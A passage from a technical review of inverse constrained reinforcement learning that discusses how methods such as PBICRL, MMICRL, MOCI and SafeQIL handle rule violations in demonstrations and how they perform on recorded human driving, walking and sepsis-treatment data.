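Most research on inverse constrained reinforcement learning avoids the problem by using demonstrations without violations. The survey by Liu and colleagues defines the task for experts who satisfy the constraints. Peng and Billard treat everything in a demonstration as permitted, so their method would mark the crossing as safe after a single lapse. Gaurav and colleagues expect that, given suboptimal demonstrations, their method would find different constraints that make the demonstrations look optimal. The method might then treat a forgetful driver as one who deliberately uses up a budget of 2%.

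The 2022 benchmark by Liu, Luo and colleagues includes tests on demonstrations that sometimes violate the constraint. To produce violations, they made the trained expert take random actions during recording, and they kept the trajectories that entered the forbidden region along with those that did not. On the half-cheetah, they compared data sets in which 20%, 50% and 80% of trajectories contained a violation. They repeated the test on the other four robots.

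As the share of demonstrations that broke the constraint rose, learners broke it much more often and collected less reward before their first violation. Performance declined most for the imitation-based method, which adds log ζ to the reward, and the plain classifier. Anwar and colleagues' feasibility network was the most robust, although its performance also dropped sharply at 80%. Liu, Luo and colleagues conclude that designing a method that tolerates violations remains an open problem.

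The feasibility network held up best, but that doesn't mean it broke the rule least often. With clean demonstrations, it had already violated the half-cheetah's constraint on 40% of test runs, while the imitation-based method had no violations, so its violation rate had much more room to rise.

A calculation with the two routes suggests one reason for its sensitivity. Suppose a perfect classifier compares equal numbers of trips from the demonstrator and the learner. It gives each road a value ζ, the demonstrator's share of the trips on that road. If the demonstrator never crosses, ζ for crossing is 0 and the penalty −log ζ is infinite. If the demonstrator crosses on 2% of trips, the penalty is finite and shrinks as the learner crosses less often. At a temptation of 1, the process settles when the learner crosses on about 26% of trips, 13 times as often as the demonstrator. A method that matches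 the demonstrator's rate, as the feasibility network is meant to do, would settle at 2%.

The benchmark's percentages count trajectories with at least one violation, not individual violating steps. If violations were independent, a rate of about one in 620 steps would put a violation in 80% of 1,000-step trajectories. But a robot that has crossed the boundary probably stays beyond it for a while, so the share of violating steps could be much larger.

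Random actions resemble lapses because they do not depend on what the robot would gain, but a driver who forgets a rule still heads for the destination, while a random action can go anywhere. Because its violations do not depend on gain, the benchmark does not cover a demonstrator who breaks the rule exactly when the gain is large enough. Such violations would be concentrated on the highest-reward trajectories, where most methods look for evidence of a rule.

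### Asking someone to rank the demonstrations

An analyst could also ask somebody which trips were good. Papadimitriou and Brown's 2024 method, PBICRL, uses such judgements to treat violations as evidence of a rule instead of noise. A person sorts the demonstrations into groups, such as good, bad and very bad, and the method looks for penalties that explain the order.

The reward for a state is a weighted sum of features, such as being inside a particular region. For each feature j, the method estimates an indicator cⱼ, which is 1 if the feature is a constraint and 0 otherwise, and a penalty wⱼ:

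r(s) = nominal reward(s) − Σⱼ cⱼ wⱼ φⱼ(s).

(Papadimitriou and Brown write the penalties as negative weights.) Unlike in BICRL, each constraint has its own penalty.

The method assumes that a person prefers trajectory i to trajectory j with probability

P(i preferred to j) = exp(βR̄ᵢ − m) / [exp(βR̄ᵢ − m) + exp(βR̄ⱼ)],

where R̄ is the average reward per step and m is a margin. With m = 0 this is the Bradley-Terry model, a standard model of paired comparisons. It has difficulty with severity, because a list of preferences shows that one trip is better than another but not by how much. A positive margin requires a larger difference in reward to explain the same preference. With β = 1 and a difference of 3, for example, the model without a margin gives a probability of 95%. A margin of 2.9 reduces this to 52%, and the difference would have to be 5.9 to reach 95% again.

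Grouping demonstrations also reduces the number of labels needed. In one test, Papadimitriou and Brown used three groups of 60 demonstrations, which gives 10,800 comparisons from 180 labels. The method then searches much as BICRL does, but each candidate only changes the rewards of recorded trajectories, so the method doesn't have to compute a new policy every time.

In that test, a simulated point moved towards a goal past an orange region with a true penalty of 10 and a red region with a true penalty of 100. A version of Bayesian preference learning without indicators assigned penalties to features that were not constraints. PBICRL identified the two constraints even without margins. To convey how much worse the red region was, the simulated expert added that the gap between bad and very bad trips was about four times the gap between good and bad ones, which brought the estimated penalties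 much closer to the true ones. In a similar test with a robot arm, the penalties were 20 and 100.

Papadimitriou and Brown also compared PBICRL with Gaurav and colleagues' method on two robots, each with a boundary at an unknown position. The half-cheetah received a penalty of 50 beyond position 8, and the ant received a penalty of 100 beyond position 10.

| Robot | Squared error in the boundary, budget method | Squared error, PBICRL | Running time, budget method | Running time, PBICRL |
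|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half-cheetah | 69.7 | 0.07 | 20,650 s | 3,298 s |
| Ant | 103.4 | 0.20 | 22,703 s | 3,165 s |

An error of 69.7 means the budget method placed the boundary about 8.3 units from its true position, close to where the robot started. PBICRL was off by about 0.3. However, PBICRL had 100 good and 100 bad demonstrations, labelled as such, while the budget method had 200 demonstrations described as good, some of which violated the constraint. The result shows how valuable the labels are, but not which method is better with the same data.

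Those labels must come from someone who knows the rule well enough to recognise a violation. The margins also require judgements about relative severity. To set the margins, Papadimitriou and Brown try several combinations, repeat the inference for each, and keep the one whose reward gaps match the expert's description. In the experiments, the rankings followed from penalties the researchers had chosen and so had none of the inconsistencies expected in human rankings.

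Averaging the reward over a trajectory also weakens the evidence from brief violations. A penalty of 50 on one step out of 500 lowers the average by only 0.1. With β = 1 and no margin, the predicted probability that a person prefers the otherwise identical clean trajectory is then only 52%. A person who saw a car briefly touch the line might prefer the clean trajectory much more strongly.

Rankings can help distinguish a driver who broke a ban by mistake from one who accepts a finite penalty, if they include the right trips. At a temptation of 1, a driver with a penalty of 4.9 and a driver with a ban would both call the crossing a mistake. At a temptation of 12, the driver with the penalty would rank the crossing above the permitted road, and the driver with the ban would rank it below. The analyst can show drivers simulated trips, so nobody has to make them. But PBICRL would still represent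 the ban as a finite penalty.

Yes-or-no labels require less of the person who gives them. *TraCeS* (2025) learns from trajectories labelled as violating or not, and infers which steps were responsible. With 1,000 labelled trajectories and up to 10% of the labels wrong, costs stayed near or below the unknown threshold on every task, and the reward fell only slightly. The method became more cautious as the errors increased. These results show robustness to an observer's mistakes, but a correctly labelled lapse still counts as a violation, and the label does not show whether the driver meant it.

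### Different rules or different goals

Sometimes the exceptions in pooled demonstrations come from particular demonstrators. *Multi-Modal Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning from a Mixture of Demonstrations* (Qiao, Liu and colleagues, 2023) considers a data set in which cars and lorries keep different distances from the vehicle in front, without labels to show which is which. A single constraint would be wrong for at least one type of vehicle.

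The method, MMICRL, alternates between sorting demonstrations by agent type and learning a constraint for each type. A neural network estimates how often each type of agent visits each state and takes each action there. The method assigns each demonstration to the type under which its steps are jointly most probable, then learns a feasibility function for each type from that type's demonstrations. Finally, it trains a policy for each type under the learned constraint, with an extra term that rewards behaviour typical of that type and unlike that of the others. The new policies produce trajectories that improve the next round of sorting.

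Qiao and colleagues sort whole trajectories because a lorry and a car may behave identically most of the time. They rely on a theorem that only one policy can produce a given pattern of visits to states and actions. They can therefore distinguish two types of demonstrator if their policies differ, but not if different rules lead to the same behaviour.

MMICRL was tested on four simulated robots, each in two versions with opposite constraints. For example, one version of the half-cheetah had to avoid positions below −3, and the other had to avoid positions above 3. The table gives the share of runs that violated the constraint in each version, both for MMICRL and for a feasibility network that does not sort the demonstrations.

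| Robot | Feasibility network without sorting | MMICRL |
|---|---|---|
| Half-cheetah | 100% and 50% | 0% and 0% |
| Ant | 0% and 67% | 0% and 0% |
| Swimmer | 79% and 100% | 55% and 28% |
| Walker | 100% and 100% | 31% and 25% |

Qiao and colleagues also randomly assigned 20% of the demonstrations to the wrong type in the first round, and MMICRL recovered from these errors. They ran a preliminary test in a simulator built from recorded highway traffic, where one type of car kept at least 20 metres from other cars and a second type kept at least 40 metres, and MMICRL had to tell the two apart. The policy learned for the first type always kept the required distance, and the policy for the second mostly did.

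However, Qiao and colleagues assume that each agent, though it may have its own rule, never breaks it. A method of this kind could therefore attribute a lapse to a different type of driver. If each trip is a separate demonstration, it can put the 98 clean trips in one group and the two crossings in another, then infer a ban for the first group and no rule for the second. That fits the record perfectly even if one forgetful driver made every trip.

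Grouping trips by driver prevents this but creates another problem. Suppose every driver has either a strict ban or no rule, and one person crosses once in 20 trips at a temptation of 1. That crossing rules out a strict ban, so the person must have no rule. Yet the probability that a driver with no rule would cross exactly once in 20 trips is only about two in ten billion. The model needs a lapse rate or a penalty as well as different types of driver.

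People may also share a rule but want different things. *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning* (Shah, Lisowska and colleagues, 2026) models groups of demonstrators with different rewards and the same hard constraints. Its method, MOCI, is not given the rewards or told which demonstration came from which group. It uses expectation-maximisation, which alternates between estimating the probability that each demonstration belongs to each group and updating the model with those probabilities as weights.

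For group k, with preference weights wₖ and share πₖ of the demonstrations, the likelihood of a trajectory is

P(τ) = I(τ, C) Σₖ πₖ exp(Rₖ(τ)) / Z(C, wₖ).

All groups share the indicator I and the constraint set C, but each has its own reward Rₖ. MOCI adjusts the preference weights using maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning. It then adds constraints one at a time, as Scobee and Sastry did, choosing the state whose removal most increases the likelihood of all the demonstrations together.

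In the main test, one demonstrator preferred to walk on grass, the other preferred rocks, and neither could enter water. From ten demonstrations of each, MOCI inferred that the water was forbidden. It also marked some ordinary cells as forbidden because neither demonstrator had visited them. On a 5-by-5 grid, its mean squared error was 0.027, compared with 0.25 for a maximum-likelihood search and 0.36 for the feasibility network.

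The separate groups may not be the main reason for this improvement. Shah and colleagues repeated the inference 50 times with one group and with two. Two groups explained the demonstrations slightly better but were only a little better at finding the constraints. The error was 0.027 with one group and 0.023 with two. The share of forbidden cells found rose from 93.5% to 95.5%, a small difference compared with the variation between runs.

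When the reward is unknown, a strong dislike can also explain the same behavior as a ban. MOCI inferred that water was forbidden and learned that both demonstrators disliked it, though either alone would explain why nobody entered the water. Shah and colleagues warn that if the threshold for adding constraints is too low, the algorithm will treat a cell the experts merely disliked as forbidden.

MOCI does not model violations. Only states that no demonstrator visited can become constraints, so if one person carelessly enters a forbidden state once, MOCI cannot infer that constraint for anyone. Shah and colleagues acknowledge that the method cannot infer chance constraints or soft constraints, such as a speed limit that an expert occasionally breaks. The analyst must also choose the number of groups in advance.

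Neither MMICRL nor MOCI represents people who have the same penalty but gain different amounts by breaking the rule. Two drivers may both have a penalty of 4.9, but one is going shopping and gains 1 by crossing, while the other is taking a patient to hospital and gains 12. The first will cross on 2% of trips and the second on almost every trip. MMICRL would tend to infer two rules, and MOCI would have to drop the shared ban. An analyst who knew the purpose of each trip could explain both drivers with one penalty.

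### Q-learning from safe demonstrations

Some recent work does without an explicit constraint. Papadopoulos and Vouros (2026), in *Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints*, build safety into the Q-value, which is the total future reward an agent expects after taking an action. Their method, SafeQIL, trains a classifier to estimate the probability φ(s) that a state comes from the demonstrations. The reward at each step is then

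φ(s) × task reward + (1 − φ(s)) × log φ(s).

In SafeQIL, the agent receives mostly the task reward in states like those demonstrated and mostly a penalty in unfamiliar ones. SafeQIL also discourages the learner from giving an unfamiliar state a higher Q-value than a similar demonstrated one. An agent that has strayed into unfamiliar states can still improve its expected reward by returning to familiar ones. Papadopoulos and Vouros contrast this with multiplying feasibilities along a trajectory, where one low value can make the whole trajectory count as infeasible.

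People used a keyboard to give 40 demonstrations of each of four simulated tasks, and their average safety cost was zero on every task. The table compares SafeQIL with VICRL and with a standard algorithm that ignores safety. Lower costs and higher rewards are better.

| Task | Cost, ignoring safety | Cost, VICRL | Cost, SafeQIL | Reward, VICRL | Reward, SafeQIL | Reward, people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
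| Reach a goal | 49.2 | 63.0 | 34.2 | 21.9 | 5.3 | 11.4 |
| Circle inside a boundary | 392.2 | 5.5 | 29.3 | 26.3 | 27.1 | 24.3 |
| Press buttons | 299.3 | 34.7 | 70.1 | −14.1 | −3.8 | 14.1 |
| Push an object | 245.4 | 55.8 | 57.2 | −9.1 | −0.6 | 7.5 |

SafeQIL reduced the cost on every task compared with ignoring safety. VICRL was safer than SafeQIL on three of the four tasks, but earned much less reward on two of those three. The methods use different reinforcement learning algorithms, which may account for some of the difference. Neither method performed nearly as well as the people, who broke no rules and still earned more reward than SafeQIL on three tasks.

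SafeQIL depends on safe demonstrations. It trains the Q-values of demonstrated actions with the full task reward and no safety penalty. If a driver crossed the line by mistake, SafeQIL would learn from that trip that crossing is safe and worth 1 more than the permitted road. Penalties from the learner's own crossings would lower the learned value of crossing, and the outcome would depend on how often each kind of crossing occurred. The method would treat a lapse, a deliberate crossing and a slide on ice the same.

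## Tests on recorded human behaviour

Most of the demonstrators so far were computer policies that researchers had trained to obey a chosen rule, so the researchers could check whether a method recovered it. A few studies use recordings of people instead. These test the methods on real behaviour, but usually nobody knows which rules the people were following, or how strictly.

### Walking round an obstacle

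Scobee and Sastry used recordings of 16 volunteers walking across a floor from a fixed start to a fixed goal, with an obstacle in between. They divided the floor into one-foot-square cells and converted each walk into a sequence of cells. They learned a nominal reward based on distance by applying maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning to walks without the obstacle. They then ran their greedy search on the walks with the obstacle, allowing it to forbid only single cells. The obstacle was the main difference between the two sets of walks, so the cause of any change in route was fairly clear.

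The search correctly inferred an obstacle in the middle of the floor. It did not mark every cell of the obstacle, but the cells it did mark made the others unlikely to be visited. It also marked three cells outside the obstacle. Scobee and Sastry note that finding the missing cells would require a lower stopping threshold, which could also cause the search to mark more cells wrongly. The missing cells hardly affect predictions for people making the same walk, but a robot crossing the room in another direction might head straight for an unmarked part of the obstacle.

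The walkers also had little to gain by stepping over the obstacle. On a grid of this size with diagonal moves, stepping two cells aside and back adds about 1.7 feet. The recordings show that people will walk a little further to avoid an obstacle, but not whether they would step over it if they were in a hurry.

### Drivers on two motorways

In *How To Not Drive*, Rezaee and Yadmellat (2021) learned constraints for a planner that chooses a self-driving car's next few seconds of movement. They used the public NGSIM data set, for which overhead cameras tracked every vehicle on a stretch of the US 101 motorway. The planner compares 91 possible paths, which combine 7 sideways positions with 13 speeds from 0 to 24 m/s. It ranks paths higher if they keep the car moving smoothly, near the speed limit and in its current lane.

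Rezaee and Yadmellat first trained a neural network to model the recorded driving. If the planner's best path included a step very unlike the recordings, they labelled that step as forbidden. They labelled the drivers' own steps as permitted, trained the constraint on both, and repeated the process.

With the learned constraint, the planner caused a collision in 0.5% of test cases and left the road in 0.3%. In another 1.6% it found no permitted path, which Rezaee and Yadmellat attribute to the constraint being too restrictive. The recorded driver got through each of those situations, so either the constraint ruled out something harmless or the 91 paths were too coarse. The paper gives no figures for the same planner without the constraint, so it is unclear how many collisions the constraint prevented. The other cars kept to their recorded movements whatever the planner did, so the test covered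 single plans rather than whole drives.

Gaurav and colleagues applied their budget method to HighD, a collection of drone recordings from German motorways. They took about 100 trips from one scene and looked for a constraint on a car's speed and its distance from the car in front, measured from centre to centre. At 20 m/s (72 km/h), the learned constraint required a gap of about 60 to 80 metres. Near 40 m/s (144 km/h), it required 125 to 150 metres. At either speed, a car takes three or four seconds to cover the required gap. The feasibility network and the imitation-based method gave similar gaps at the lower speed and 160 to 180 metres at the higher one. These two methods also assigned high costs to some very large gaps, which makes little sense as a safety rule. They assigned high costs to more of the situations the recorded drivers had been in than the budget method did.

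A gap that grows with speed is plausible, but these gaps are well above the two-second recommendation that Liu, Luo and colleagues cite. The drivers may have been cautious, or the road may have been fairly empty, in which case they could have kept very large gaps without following any rule.

The second test used about 1,000 lane changes from ExiD, another set of German motorway recordings. Gaurav and colleagues looked for a constraint on sideways speed that depended on the car's distance from the middle of the target lane. Their method learned that a car far from the target lane should not move away from it, while a car within about 2.5 metres could move either way. The imitation-based method ruled out some of what the drivers had done, and the feasibility network did not produce a reasonable constraint.

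This result may reflect how Gaurav and colleagues chose the trips more than any rule. They kept only trips in which a car completed a single lane change with no other vehicle in the target lane. A driver who started to change lanes and then turned back would not be in the data. The remaining drivers wanted to reach the target lane, so they had no reason to move away from it, whether or not they thought doing so was forbidden.

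### Why the benchmark trained its own drivers

Gaurav and colleagues did not know the true constraint, so they could judge their results only by whether they looked sensible and fitted the recordings. Liu, Luo and colleagues wanted a benchmark for checking whether a learned constraint was correct. They argue that such a benchmark cannot use recordings of real drivers as demonstrations, because nobody knows exactly which constraints those drivers satisfy.

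They therefore kept the HighD roads and traffic but generated new demonstrations. They divided the recordings into 3,041 scenes, replaced one recorded car with a computer-controlled one, and let the other vehicles follow their recorded paths. They then trained this car to obey either a speed limit of 40 m/s or a minimum distance of 20 metres from other cars, and used its trips without violations as demonstrations.

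Liu, Luo and colleagues chose speed and distance limits to suit the test. They also tried speed limits of 30 and 35 m/s, which are closer to those in most countries, but each car started at its recorded speed, which was often already above the limit because the recordings came from motorways without one. They also tried minimum distances of 40 and 60 metres, but the trained car often drove off the road to keep that far from other cars. The final limits are useful for comparing methods, but they are not estimates of what the recorded drivers considered acceptable.

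The table shows the share of test runs that violated each limit, and the average reward collected before any violation.

| Method | Violations, speed | Violations, distance | Reward, speed | Reward, distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation-based method | 14% | 19% | −19.3 | −17.0 |
| Plain classifier | 33% | 33% | −0.3 | 3.8 |
| Feasibility network | 31% | 41% | 1.0 | 2.2 |
| VICRL | 24% | 31% | −0.9 | 4.6 |

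The imitation-based method broke the limits least often, but its car left the road much more often than the other methods' cars did. The other three methods' rewards varied so much between runs that the differences in reward between those three methods mean little.

Later researchers reused this setting. Subramanian and colleagues report that CA-ICRL, at 70% confidence, had fewer violations and more reward than the methods they compared it with. Baert, Mazzaglia and colleagues criticise the limits as arbitrary, and point out that even a car trained with the true constraint could not avoid violations completely. A good score in this setting shows that a method can recover an artificial rule in realistic traffic, but it is not evidence about human drivers.

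### Rules that a person can read

Baert, Leroux and Simoens (2023), in *Learning Safety Constraints From Demonstration Using One-Class Decision Trees*, also used the recordings of human drivers in HighD. Their method describes the recorded behaviour as a set of boxes, each defined by ranges of speed, distance to nearby cars and distance to the edges of the road. At first, it forbids anything outside the boxes. A learning agent then drives under these rules, and the method drops any rule that the agent hardly ever tries to break. This partly accounts for whether drivers had a reason to break a rule, because it removes rules that nobody would gain from breaking.

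The result is a list of conditions that a person can check. Among other things, a car had to:

- drive at between 20.67 and 47.47 m/s (74 and 171 km/h);
- stay at least 18.83 metres from the cars in front and behind;
- keep its sideways speed below about 1 m/s.

Another rule pushed the car towards the left lane when the cars there were far away. Baert, Leroux and Simoens say it is debatable whether this is desirable.

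Because the rules are readable, their weaknesses are easier to see. The method sets limits at the lowest and highest recorded values of each quantity, so 171 km/h may just be the speed of the fastest car. As an absolute rule, the minimum speed would forbid a driver to stop behind an accident. The minimum gap of 18.83 metres is less than one second of driving at 20.67 m/s, whereas Gaurav and colleagues found a gap of three or four seconds. It is unclear whether either gap is the drivers' own rule. Both studies used HighD, but this method took the most extreme values recorded for any driver, while Gaurav and colleagues used about 100 trips from one scene and allowed a small average cost.

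Since the true constraints were unknown, Baert, Leroux and Simoens measured how often the trained car crashed or left the road. It did both less often than a car trained without constraints or one given hand-designed penalties for crashing and leaving the road. It also earned more reward. The learned rules are therefore useful for driving safely, whether or not the recorded drivers followed them.

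### Physicians and high doses

*Offline Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe-Critical Decision Making in Healthcare* (Fang, Liu and Gong, 2024) uses MIMIC-III, a database of intensive-care records, to study sepsis treatment. Physicians treat sepsis partly with vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure. Typical doses are 0.1 to 0.2 micrograms per kilogram of body weight per minute, and doses above 0.75 are associated with higher mortality.

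Fang and colleagues made the cost depend on the patient's history, because two patients in the same condition may need different treatment if their histories differ. They could not experiment on patients, so they trained a model to imitate the recorded treatments and predict the patient's response. They then used the model to generate treatment sequences with unusually high rewards and labelled these as violations. Training raised the cost of the generated sequences and lowered the cost of the recorded ones.

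Mortality rose with the learned cost, which Fang and colleagues take as evidence that the cost reflects the quality of medical decisions. But the cost also rose with standard measures of severity of illness, such as blood lactate. Sicker patients die more often even with the best treatment, so the link with mortality does not show that physicians had broken a rule.

The table shows how often each policy chose a high dose or a sudden change in dose.

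| Decision | Physicians | Ordinary reinforcement learning | Policy with the learned cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dose above 0.75 | 2.27% | 7.44% | 0% |
| Dose above 0.9 | 1.71% | 7.40% | 0% |
| Change of more than 0.75 | 2.45% | 21.00% | 0% |
| Change of more than 0.9 | 1.88% | 20.62% | 0% |

Fang and colleagues count it as a success that their policy never gave a dose above 0.75. Its highest dose was 0.11, near the bottom of the typical range. Physicians went above 0.75 in about one decision in 44, perhaps by mistake, but perhaps because a patient in severe shock would otherwise have died. If the high doses were deliberate, the physicians treated 0.75 as a limit they could exceed when enough was at stake, but the learned policy made no such exceptions. The 0.75 threshold also came from medical research, not from the physicians' behaviour.

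Fang and colleagues compared policies using equal numbers of patients who had survived and patients who had died. For each policy, they selected the half whose recorded treatment was closest to the policy's recommendations. With the learned cost, 60.0% of this half had survived, compared with 51.2% for ordinary reinforcement learning. But the same algorithm without any cost reached 58.9%, so most of the improvement did not come from the constraint. Less ill patients also tend to need lower doses, so a policy that always recommends low doses may score well just because it matches their treatment.

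### A barrier, a law or a habit

Some of the most recent tests cannot show how strictly people follow a rule. Papadopoulos and Vouros used safe demonstrations of benchmark tasks, Zhang and colleagues used simulated robots, and *Active Constraint Learning in High Dimensions from Demonstrations* combined simulations with a robot arm.

The studies of walkers, drivers and physicians can show that an inferred constraint matches where people go or what they do. None of them tested whether these people would ever make an exception, either by asking them or by deliberately changing how much they would gain from one. The studies also don't show why people avoid something, because a physical obstacle, a legal limit and a habit can all produce the same gap in the data.

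In a hypothetical example, three drivers each make 1,000 trips at a temptation of 1, and none of them crosses the middle of the road. A concrete barrier stops the first. The second could cross a solid line, but the law and the fear of a fine amount to a penalty of 10. The third keeps to one side out of habit and considers crossing on only one trip in 10,000.

| Reason for not crossing | Chance of 1,000 trips without a crossing | Crossings at temptation 12 | Crossings at temptation 1 once the law allows it |
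|---|---|---|---|
| Barrier | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Law, with a penalty of 10 | 88% | 88% | 73% |
| Habit | 93% | 0.01% | 0.01% |

A maximum-likelihood search for hard constraints would infer the same ban from all three records. Changing the law would show which driver had stayed in lane because of it. Scobee and Sastry's comparison similarly shows that the obstacle caused the detour. Measuring how strongly someone holds a rule requires a larger temptation, but even that would not distinguish the barrier from the habit, because the third driver would refuse almost every time at a temptation of 12 without ever having decided that crossing was wrong.
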